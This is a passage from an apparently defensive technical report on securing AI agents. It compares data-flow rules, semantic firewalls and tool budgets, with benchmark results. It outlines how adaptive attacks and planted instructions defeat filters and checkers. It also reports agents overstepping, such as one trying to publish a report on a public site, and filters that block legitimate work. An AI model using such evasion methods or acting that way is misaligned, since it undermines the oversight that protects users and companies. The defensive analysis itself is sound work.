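| Benchmark | Change in attack success | Change in tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (office tasks only) | −23.7 points | +12.7 points |
| AgentDyn | −40.9 points | +6.5 points |
| AgentLeak (disclosing private data) | −66.9 points | Not measured |
| WildClawBench (ten safety tasks) | −25 points | +8 points |

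They also compared it with nine other defences on AgentDyn, using the model Qwen3 235B. Their system completed 61% of the tasks and no attack succeeded. The other defences either stopped most attacks but completed few tasks, as CaMeL and Progent did, or completed many tasks but stopped few attacks.

The improvement in usefulness came from what the harness did after a refusal. Compared with no defence, the share of tasks completed fell by 36.2 percentage points when the harness ended the task at the first broken rule, and by 10.5 points when it returned a generic warning and let the agent continue. The share rose by 6.5 points when the message explained which rule the agent had broken and where it could find acceptable data. Attack success was close to zero in all three versions. Other enforcement points could easily add similar explanations.

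The 0% on AgentDyn relies on a language model as well as data-flow checks. Some of the benchmark's documents contain both planted instructions and information the task needs, so no rule about the source can separate them. For these documents, the system uses a language model to check whether the text contains instructions for the agent. AgentDyn's tests also used only one style of attack. The hand-corrected examples came from the same kinds of task as the tests, an advantage that Progent's automatic rules probably didn't have. Kimi K2.5 completed fewer AgentDojo tasks with the rules than without them because some rules were too strict.

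### What the guarantee depends on

A data-flow check can be perfectly reliable and still enforce the wrong policy, because people have to supply the labels and people or models have to write the rules. For the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. It might label its customer database as trusted, forgetting that the database contains delivery notes written by customers. FIDES can label each field separately, so it can handle this case if someone remembers to mark the notes as untrusted.

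Detailed rules have a similar problem. *SPA* (2026) observes that they can express conditions that simple labels can't, but that the guarantee depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a Progent user who makes an ambiguous request or approves the wrong expansion can end up with excessive permissions, and that Progent's checks reduce this risk without eliminating it.

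The tracking can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels could miss information leaked through which branch a program takes, or through the loop that retries failed programs, which runs outside the label tracking. They built an alternative, Randori, whose tracking has a computer-checked proof. With GPT-5.2 and its rules on, Randori completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, twice CaMeL's share. The proof rules out tracking errors of this kind, but it doesn't guarantee that the company labelled its delivery notes correctly.

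### Harm that breaks no rule

Even with correct labels, an agent can do damage using data and tools that the rules allow. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from Progent's scope, giving the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer one product among several valid options. In FIDES, planted text can still distort a summary that the agent has permission to send. In the lost parcel case, a false tracking page could lead CaMeL's fixed program to issue a refund that nobody is owed.

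The file agent that destroyed the last copy of a document would also pass most of these checks, because the user asked for each step, the files were the user's own, and nothing left the computer. STAC's chains pose the same problem, because the user is the attacker, and Progent, FIDES and Environment Steering all assume an honest user. Data-flow rules therefore catch harmful chains that move data from the wrong source or to the wrong recipient, but miss many others. Costa and colleagues note that their check could also consider the agent's earlier actions, which would allow a rule against deleting the last copy of a file.

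The hardest case for these rules is a request to follow instructions in a document. Only two of 1,296 attack runs against Randori succeeded, both on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. A rule can block or allow every payment based on an untrusted file, but it can't separate real bills from fake ones because both carry the same label.

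Randori lets the planning model exempt some data from the rules before it reads anything from outside. When Garby and colleagues removed that option, they blocked this attack too, but the share of tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. The CaMeL paper excludes such cases from the attacks it claims to stop. TypeGuard, a similar system, lost almost half its completed tasks when its rules were on, and its paper suggests asking the user to confirm the action. For the payment file, that would mean showing the user the payee and the amount, and saying that both came from a file someone else could have changed.

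## How well do semantic firewalls judge tool calls?

A data-flow rule can't distinguish a fake bill from a real one, but an employee might notice a strange amount or an unfamiliar payee. A semantic firewall is meant to automate this judgment by checking whether the meaning of a tool call fits the task.

### Two uses of the term

Most of the semantic firewall control in OWASP's ASI02 concerns the identity of tools. Under this control, developers should also validate what a call is intended to do, but the wording Velida quotes gives no method for this.

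People also use the term more broadly for any classifier or language model that judges whether a call fits the user's task. OWASP's list puts much of that job under a different control, the intent gate. Velida, for example, suggests that an intent gate could reject tools that don't match the conversation. A company that says it has a semantic firewall might therefore have a strict lookup of tool names, a second model that reviews calls, or both. The lookup is ordinary code and fairly easy to get right. Most of the published evidence is about the much harder task of judging meaning.

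### What the checker reads and returns

Suppose the office assistant, while handling a lost parcel, requests a tool call that would email customer records to an unfamiliar address. The harness holds the call and gives it to the checker, along with part of the conversation. The checker compares the call with the user's request and usually with a list of forbidden actions. It returns a verdict, often with a reason, and the harness runs or refuses the call.

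Designs differ most in how much of the conversation the checker reads. The table compares Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, OpenAI's *Auto-review* for Codex, and Claude Code's auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

| Checker | What it reads | What it compares | After a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignmentCheck | The agent's reasoning and actions so far | The whole record with the user's stated goal | The agent stops |
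| Auto-review | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and results | One action with the user's intent and a security policy | The agent gets the reason, and must find a safer way or ask the user |
| Auto mode | The user's messages and the tool calls | One action with block rules, exceptions and the user's intent | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way |

A checker that reads tool results can trace where an email address came from, but text planted in those results can also mislead it. Anthropic therefore withholds tool results from its checker. It also withholds the agent's own messages, so that they can't influence the checker to approve something. But if an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

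Anthropic tried letting the checker read the agent's messages and the tool results as well, and it did worse on cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user asked. When the checker read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Auto mode also runs when one agent delegates to another. To avoid the problem in the invoice fraud, the harness checks the first agent's instruction before handing it over, while it can still be compared with the user's own words. When the second agent finishes, the checker reviews that agent's actions but can only add a warning to the results.

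The checker can also fail. Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), a self-assessment of its Agent Governance Toolkit, reports that the injection detector fails closed by treating its own errors as attacks. OpenAI reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Both coding products also limit repeated refusals. Auto mode stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, then turns to the user or, if no user is present, ends the process. Auto-review interrupts after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

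### What pattern matching misses

The cheapest checker is a list of suspicious phrases. Microsoft's toolkit includes one, and the self-assessment is unusually frank about its gaps:

| Planted instruction | Does the detector cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Known English phrases that override instructions | Yes |
| The same meaning in different words | No |
| Other languages | No |
| Text in the results of a tool | No |

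The last gap matters most for the office assistant, because complaints and tracking pages reach it through tools. The toolkit's gateway also detects only two kinds of personal data, US social security numbers and credit card numbers, so it would let a customer's home address through.

A developer might also install the detector and get no protection from it. In version 1.1.0 of the toolkit, none of the adapters that connect it to agent frameworks called the detector before an action. Microsoft found this kind of gap, where detection exists but nothing acts on it, in six of the ten risks it assessed. Another problem is that the audit log stores the full arguments of every call by default, including any passwords or personal data. The assessment dates from April 2026, and later versions may have fixed some of these problems. For rephrased and non-English attacks, Microsoft recommends adding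 a model-based detector, LlamaFirewall.

### LlamaFirewall

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines three guards that Meta uses in production. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for attacks in text from users and tools. AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to compare the agent's behaviour with the user's goal. CodeShield looks for security flaws in code that the agent writes.

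Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an AI travel agent that reads a review site where someone has planted an instruction to send out the user's chat history. If PromptGuard detects the planted text, the system drops the page. If not, AlignmentCheck should flag the agent when it starts summarizing the chat history, which has nothing to do with planning a trip. The system then stops the agent before it sends anything.

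On AgentDojo, the two guards together cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news summary of the work. Learnopoly's *META AI OPEN-SOURCE LLAMAFIREWALL* reports that PromptGuard alone cut the rate to 7.5% and AlignmentCheck alone to 2.9%. Reading for meaning therefore helped more than looking for attack phrases. With both guards on, the share of tasks completed fell modestly, to 42.7%.

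On a private set of test cases, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. The 83% is fairly close to the cut of about 84% in the other test, from 17.6% to 2.9%. Chennabasappa and colleagues still call AlignmentCheck experimental and present the whole system as a final layer of defence.

### Translating messages instead of judging them

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, argue that detection is a losing game. Whenever a detector learns to recognize one manipulative message, an attacker can write another with the same meaning. Their system is for an assistant that negotiates with outside agents, such as a travel company's. It doesn't try to decide whether a message is malicious. It translates every message into a form that leaves no room for persuasion:

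1. A language model converts the message into fixed fields, such as room type and price per night.
2. Ordinary code checks each field against the permitted values and removes everything else.
3. The code replaces names, such as those of hotels, with neutral labels.

The assistant reads only the result. Even if a message fools the model in the first step, the code in the second step removes any instruction, because no field exists for one. A second firewall makes the user's data less precise before the assistant receives it, for example by replacing a home address with a region. That firewall never reads the outside agent's messages, so they can't influence it.

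Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the system on 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. With GPT-5, it cut the success rate of attempts to extract private data from about 85% to 10%, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant from 60% to 3%. In the travel tests, translation alone cut successful manipulation from 55% to 1%. The two firewalls protected private data better together, letting 8% of attempts succeed, compared with 21% for translation alone and 29% for the second firewall alone. GPT-5 covered almost as much of each travel task as it did without the firewalls, while Gemini 2.5 Pro covered about four percentage points less in the privacy tests.

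About three quarters of the remaining manipulation was upselling, mostly of insurance. An add-on the user doesn't need is still a valid product with a valid price, so it fits the fields. False information fits them too, so a false tracking page could still lead to a refund, as it could with CaMeL. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest extending the method to tool results, but they tested it only on conversations between agents. The method also requires someone to list the fields in advance, which is feasible for hotel bookings but much harder for customer complaints.

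### Checkers in daily use

The best-documented checkers of 2026 are in Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit its own project without review, and sends riskier calls to a model. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, it reviews the call again, this time reasoning through the case. Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real tool calls from its staff's use, 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

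| | Harmless calls blocked | Unwanted actions missed | Data theft missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history.

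People may judge tool calls worse than semantic firewalls do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than they would with their own code, and Anthropic has a product to promote. Even so, the gap is large, and real users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests.

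*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for Codex. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests it received. It refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that exceeded the user's wishes and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% if it includes deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those misses minor.

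These rates depend heavily on how clear the cases are. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test that placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Some of the misses were actions auto mode never sends to its model. Among the actions it does send, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The test covered only 253 actions and was hard by design, so 81% is not an estimate of everyday performance. The results suggest that the checker is weakest when a request leaves the target unclear, which is also when an agent is likely to choose the wrong one.

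Comparing a call with the user's request also gives little protection against the user. Auto-review approves some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them, so it might well approve the last deletion in the file example. STAC's prompt-based defences had the same weakness.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from attacks written before the checker was tested, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, though most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

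Four of the 12 defenses were filters that look for malicious text. An automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including PromptGuard, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts didn't look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of ordinary text.

Another defence, MELON, is closer to a check on tool calls. It runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same call again, because the call must then have come from the data. The attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

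Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had plenty of computing power, and their search against the filters received each filter's confidence score. A stranger who plants text on a web page would usually get much less feedback. But more than 500 people also took part in a contest with limited information, and between them they succeeded in every scenario tested. The study didn't include AlignmentCheck, auto mode or Auto-review, so its percentages don't apply to them directly.

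The 2026 evidence on those newer checkers is mixed. The test Anthropic commissioned recorded no successful attacks on auto mode across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the models had no checker, so the checker had almost nothing to stop. The Codex result is more informative, because Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attackers had optimized their texts against an older Claude model and hadn't adapted them to either checker. The researcher wunderwuzzi, who targeted auto mode directly, had much more success.

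Defenders can adapt too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that worked. Anthropic improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On a second set that Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The fixes therefore worked on new examples, but the second set wasn't written to defeat the improved checker, and another round might well have found new weaknesses.

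### Filters that block legitimate work

A filter can also stop attacks by stopping nearly everything. AgentDyn, the benchmark on which CaMeL completed no tasks, makes this visible with its helpful third-party instructions. Li and colleagues tested three text filters on it, as well as Tool Filter, which chooses the relevant tools at the start and removes the rest. These are the results with GPT-4o:

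| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard couldn't separate helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard 2 did little harm when there was no attack, but it let most attacks through, and when it did find planted text, it discarded the whole tool result, including what the agent needed. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at first but turned out to be necessary. The Cisco system could make the same mistake when it checks each tool against the task, although it judges tools as the agent requests them.

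Li and colleagues found a better balance in Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions. It completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of attacks succeeded. But Nasr and colleagues had also tested it on AgentDojo, where their adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. A good result on one test therefore doesn't show that a defence will work on another.

Li and colleagues say AgentDyn's attacks are weak against the latest models. AgentDyn also didn't test a checker like auto mode, which judges the agent's actions instead of filtering what the agent reads. *StepGuard* (2026) puts a model that judges actions in front of each tool call, and uses AgentDyn to test whether agents can still finish their work.

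Vague requests make tool calls harder to check. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark of injection defences, sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open. Only 18 are fully specified. The user leaves the action itself open in 12 and some detail of it open in 30. In those 42 tasks, a checker that relies on the request has no exact answer to compare calls with.

### Nine attacks and 1,000 false alarms

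Even a fairly accurate checker raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. A checker catches 90% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- malicious calls stopped: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Only about one flag in 112 is a real attack. Catching all ten attacks would hardly change that, because nearly all the flags come from the many harmless calls. For half the flags to be real, the checker could wrongly flag only about 9 harmless calls a day, or 0.009% of them. If the published error rates applied to these calls, auto mode's 0.4% would produce about 400 false alarms a day and AlignmentCheck's 2.5% about 2,500.

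How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after a flag. If employees spent two minutes on each of the 1,000 false alarms, they would need about 33 hours a day, and they would probably soon start approving calls without reading them. If the harness refuses the call and lets the agent try another way, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. But retries also help attackers. If the checker had an independent 10% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). This is a good reason to limit repeated refusals.

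Sending the checker fewer calls can also reduce false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer refused 7 of the other 720. The agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At that rate, 100,000 actions a day would lead to about 30 interruptions. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven refusals were correct, and the reviewer can't catch harm done inside the sandbox.

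The false alarm rate can also change suddenly. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that a 9 July update to the Codex reviewer's instructions made it flag routine uploads to private code repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old version four days later. A company that relies on such a checker should probably test each update on a sample of its ordinary calls first.

### One layer, or false assurance?

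The main argument against these checkers is that companies may see a good score and take risks they would otherwise avoid. A checker that catches 90% of a fixed set of attacks may stop a smaller share of a determined attacker's attempts, because the attacker can look for attacks it misses. OpenAI warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who had turned approval requests off, but the company concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads each one.

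The argument for keeping a checker is that it can catch actions nobody wrote a rule for. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Nobody had attacked the agent, so a filter for planted text would have found nothing, and an egress allow-list that included the site would have allowed the upload. Nasr and colleagues also think detectors are worth having as part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

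Keeping a checker seems better than going without one, as long as the company sets the agent's permissions as if the checker weren't there. The office assistant would still have a cap on refunds and a rule about who can receive each customer's data, and the checker might catch a refund that those limits allow but that is for the wrong order. If the company raised the cap because the checker seemed to be working well, the next wrong refund it missed could cost more.

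## What harm can a tool budget limit?

A tool budget is a ceiling on the calls, money, tokens or data that an agent may use in a task or period. A cap on refunds, for example, limits losses without anyone having to judge whether a particular refund is right.

### What to count, and where

A budget needs a counter that the agent can't change, so the count belongs in the harness or in the service the agent calls. The limits below are examples for the office assistant. Tokens are the word fragments model providers bill for.

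| Budget | Where to count | Example limit | At the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls | In the harness, before each call | 10 calls a task | End the task and report what is done |
| Rate | In the harness or the service | 30 database queries a minute | Slow down |
| Money | In the refund system | $50 a refund | Ask an employee |
| Tokens | In the program that passes requests to the model | 100,000 tokens a task | Stop, or switch to a cheaper model |
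| Records returned | In the database tool | 5 customer records a task | Withdraw access until someone reviews the task |

Writing the limit into the model's instructions isn't enough. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, cite evidence that models often exceed tight token limits set in their instructions. They also compared eight frameworks for building agents and found that all eight could limit the number of steps and the running time, but none had a built-in spending limit.

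A budget also needs the right scope. In Microsoft's comparison of five cost-control tools, three set budgets for a project, user, key or team, and only one sets them for a single run. If a team has only a monthly budget, one runaway task could spend all of it.

### The most that the assistant can lose

Suppose the company caps each refund at $50 and each task at ten tool calls. Even if every call is a wrong refund:

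loss per task ≤ 10 × $50 = $500

That may sound tolerable, but the assistant handles 200 tasks a day:

loss per day ≤ 200 × $500 = $100,000

A daily cap of $2,000 on total refunds would reduce the worst case to $2,000 a day, or $14,000 if nobody noticed for a week. If the cap resets at midnight, the assistant could still pay out $4,000 within a few minutes, half before midnight and half after. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period would prevent this.

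A limit of five records per task still lets an agent retrieve 1,000 records a day if it runs 200 tasks. Bhavsar and colleagues recommend capping database queries per session, so that an agent can't extract records in bulk even if the rules on which clients it may look up are misconfigured. But a single query can return thousands of records, so the tool should count records as well as queries.

Rate limits mostly slow attacks down. OWASP's *Input threats* gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions. At one a minute, it would take about a week. That gives a company a good chance to catch the attack, but only if somebody is watching the logs.

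### What "adaptive" means

ASI02's version of this control is called "adaptive tool budgeting", but published designs differ in what they adapt. Bhavsar and colleagues describe ceilings with automatic throttling, so the harness slows the agent down when it uses too much. OWASP also suggests adjusting the limits to the risk, with tighter ones for agents that process untrusted content. The office assistant might be allowed ten calls for an ordinary task but only four more after it opens an outside web page.

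In Ye and Tan's design, when an agent finishes early, its unused budget returns to a shared pool for agents that need more. Four of the five tools in Microsoft's comparison can change how a run proceeds as well as stop it, for instance by sending work to a different model.

A budget that rises automatically with recent use would be risky, because an attacker could raise the limit by slowly increasing use. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting budgets from ordinary runs and freezing them before the agent starts work. A sensible compromise is to let software tighten a budget but require a person to loosen it.

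### Sharing a budget with helpers

Delegation can multiply a tool budget. If an assistant limited to ten calls hands its work to five helpers with ten calls each, the helpers can make fifty calls in total. If each call can issue a $50 refund, the possible loss rises from $500 to $2,500. The total would rise again if each helper could delegate to five more.

Helpers should therefore draw on the parent's budget. Ye and Tan express this as a conservation law. If the parent has budget B and gives helper *i* an allowance of *bᵢ*, then:

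Σ *bᵢ* ≤ B

The parent also keeps a reserve, typically 10–15%, for coordination and surprises. In 50 test runs with three agents, the allowances always added up correctly, but one agent still used 56,000 tokens on an allowance of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it.

One reason is that two helpers may check a shared counter at the same moment, both find one refund left, and both issue it. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this with parallel helpers that shared an unprotected counter, and they overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock that let only one helper use the counter at a time, they never overspent. Khan also built a version in the programming language Rust, in which code that copies a budget or spends it twice won't compile.

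Lost messages cause a subtler problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two workers:

1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the pool.
4. B uses that allowance for another payment.
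5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three payments on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang propose keeping A's allowance reserved until the payment service confirms what happened, however long that takes. They prove that this keeps spending within the limit if every payment passes through a trusted gateway. The drawback is that some unspent budget may stay locked.

### Reserving the cost before the call

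A token budget has another timing problem, because the exact number of tokens a model call uses isn't known until the call ends. A monitor that checks only between calls can therefore detect a large call too late, as with the agent that used 56,000 tokens.

Chen and colleagues address this by reserving the most a call could use:

reservation = input tokens + maximum output tokens

The program that forwards requests to the model makes a call only if the remaining budget covers the amount reserved for it. Afterwards, it charges the actual use and releases the rest of the reservation. This keeps spending within the limit as long as the provider enforces the maximum output.

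Khan warns that this condition can fail for reasoning models, because some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. Cautious estimates also tie up money. Khan's default estimator would reserve about $3,000 a day for 1,000 sessions that actually cost $500. More accurate estimates reduce the excess, but the most accurate method added one to two seconds to each call.

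### Loops and inflated bills

Budgets are the most direct defence against attacks that make an agent waste resources. OWASP calls these resource overload (T4) and relates them to unbounded consumption, a broader entry in its list for language model applications. Agents are especially exposed because they can start tasks and recruit other agents without a person asking each time. FINOS's *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls* covers the financial version, in which an attacker tries to run up a large bill or a bad loop produces one.

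In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on six models in a simulator. A malicious tool drew the agent into a long series of wordy calls before giving it the correct result. In the most extreme case, average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. The attack worked and the agent still answered correctly in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark. Safety models that read the whole record flagged less than 3% of the attacks, presumably because the record contained nothing offensive or dangerous. The attack also slowed other work on the same machines to about half its normal speed.

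The 658 is so high partly because the normal answer was so short. Dong and Lu (2026), in *Clawdrain*, give a better idea of the bill. They installed a malicious add-on in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it with three commercial models. These are the costs for an ordinary request and for the strongest version of the main attack, at list prices:

| Model | Ordinary request | Under attack | Increase |
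| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times |

The Claude run also failed to return the expected result. The ordinary requests were different tasks from the attacked one, so the ratios only roughly measure the attack's effect. Most of the extra tokens were input, because the agent reread its growing history at every step. A limit on the length of each answer would have missed most of the increase.

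Based on the Claude figures, the office assistant's bill at 200 tasks a day would rise from about $37 to $202. That increase is far less serious than $100,000 in wrong refunds. The danger is greater when a loop runs for days. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

Such a loop can happen without an attacker. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public records of 21 agent projects. The sample can't show how common the problem is, because Khan looked for projects that had reported it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, less than 1% of those scanned, but the scan can't find an agent that simply makes no progress.

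Most popular frameworks already offer a limit on steps, but Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave it out or put it in the wrong place. In one project, the loop was inside the code that calls the model, and it continued for as long as the model kept requesting web searches. A limit on the agent's main loop wouldn't have helped, because the agent was still on its first step.

### How well budgets contain these attacks

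Zhou and colleagues also tried limiting tokens and tool calls. The limits capped the cost, but most attacks still worked and used as much of the budget as possible. A budget doesn't detect attacks, so an attack can still be expensive if the budget is generous.

Chen and colleagues tested a more elaborate system on customer service tasks. Before the agent starts, the system divides the job into steps and gives each step a single token budget, which the agent can't renew by retrying. If a step runs out of budget or gets stuck, the agent can try to recover using a small, fixed pool of tokens shared between steps. The table gives average results for Qwen3.8-Flash under the strongest version of each attack.

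| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Effect on tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Unwanted text that stays in the agent's history | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down from 57% to 43% |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up from 43% to 48% |

The system worked best against oversized results, where there was the most waste to prevent. Against the unwanted text, it saved 23% of the tokens but completed fewer tasks. Some tasks that would have succeeded by using many tokens failed under the budget, which could suit an attacker who wants to disrupt the service.

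### Spending limits in payments

A payment provider can enforce a budget even if the company's own harness has a bug. Khan gives the example of ATXP, which refuses a request when the agent's wallet is empty. A company that puts $500 in the wallet can lose at most that much until someone refills it. But the refusal may come halfway through a task, and the limit doesn't recover money the agent has already paid to the wrong person.

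Another approach is to put the limit in the agent's credential. Zhu and Wang discuss AIP, a system for identifying agents. Its credentials can include a maximum in dollars, which can only shrink as agents pass the credential on. The credential doesn't keep a running total of spending, so two helpers with $500 credentials could spend $1,000 between them unless other software adds up their payments.

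Zhu and Wang also describe EpochX, a marketplace where agents do paid work. It sets aside the reward when a task begins and pays it out when someone accepts the result. This prevents a buyer from promising the same money twice, though somebody still has to judge whether the work deserves payment.

Khan notes that Amazon's Bedrock service can limit the cost of running models by withdrawing access when a session passes its spending threshold. Bedrock can't set separate budgets for several agents in one session or cover models from other providers, so a company may still need its own spending counter.

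### Harm within the budget

A limit on the number of calls doesn't limit the harm each call can do. OWASP's booking agent reserved 500 seats instead of one, and a limit of one booking would not have stopped it. The harness also needs to limit the number of seats in each booking. Similarly, an assistant with one email left in its budget can still send the whole customer list.

A call budget also does little to stop short chains of calls. STAC's attacks take two to six calls, so a ten-call limit would allow them all. The file agent needed only three requests to destroy the last copy of a document. Lowering the limit to two would block that sequence, but also much ordinary work.

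Tool budgets are most useful for limiting harm that adds up over many calls, such as wrong refunds, leaked records or wasted tokens. They are poor at preventing harm that a single call can cause, such as deleting a database or revealing a password. For those actions, a company needs to restrict the tool or have a person approve the call.

### Long tasks and shared quotas

People usually object to tight budgets because they stop legitimate work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a fixed limit, such as 25 steps, loses work on tasks that need more steps. It recommends also checking for repeated actions, which can catch a loop earlier, and returning partial results to the user with a request for guidance.

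In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, agents wrote and revised code for 70 problems. Limits cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. Success fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference of five problems. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real decline. The limited agents had a 50,000-token cap, regular updates on their remaining budget and fewer rounds of revision. The experiment doesn't show which of these saved the tokens, but the limited agents' average use was far below the cap.

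Chen and colleagues got better results by basing budgets on ordinary runs. Without an attack, Qwen completed 76% of the tasks with or without budgets, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 86% with them and 83% without. During attacks, Qwen completed 55% to 64% of the tasks with the recovery pool, but only 21% to 31% without it. These tasks had known steps and a reliable way to check each step, which an open-ended research job may not have.

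The right response to reaching a tool budget's limit depends on the task. Arcjet's *AI agent security* points out that a research agent can often return useful partial results, while a payment workflow must stop, because a half-finished sequence is worse than a refused one. But stopping partway through also leaves the sequence half finished, so it would be safer for the harness to check before the first payment that the budget covers the whole sequence.

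An attacker can also use up a shared budget. In one of OWASP's T4 scenarios, an attacker sends an agent so many requests that the agent exhausts the company's quota with an outside service, which blocks everyone else and leaves the company with the bill. A daily refund cap has the same weakness, since $2,000 in fraudulent refunds would leave nothing for honest customers.

OWASP recommends a limit for each user, so that one person can't use up the whole budget, and a total limit, to reduce the damage from someone with many accounts. OWASP also allows exceptions where a limit could block something critical, such as emergency dispatch. For the office assistant, the refund limit should apply to the customer who receives the money, because a limit on the employee who started the task would count every customer's refunds together. Once the company reaches its daily cap, the assistant could keep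 preparing refunds for an employee to approve, so honest customers would wait longer but still get their money.

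## When should an agent refuse to act on ambiguity?

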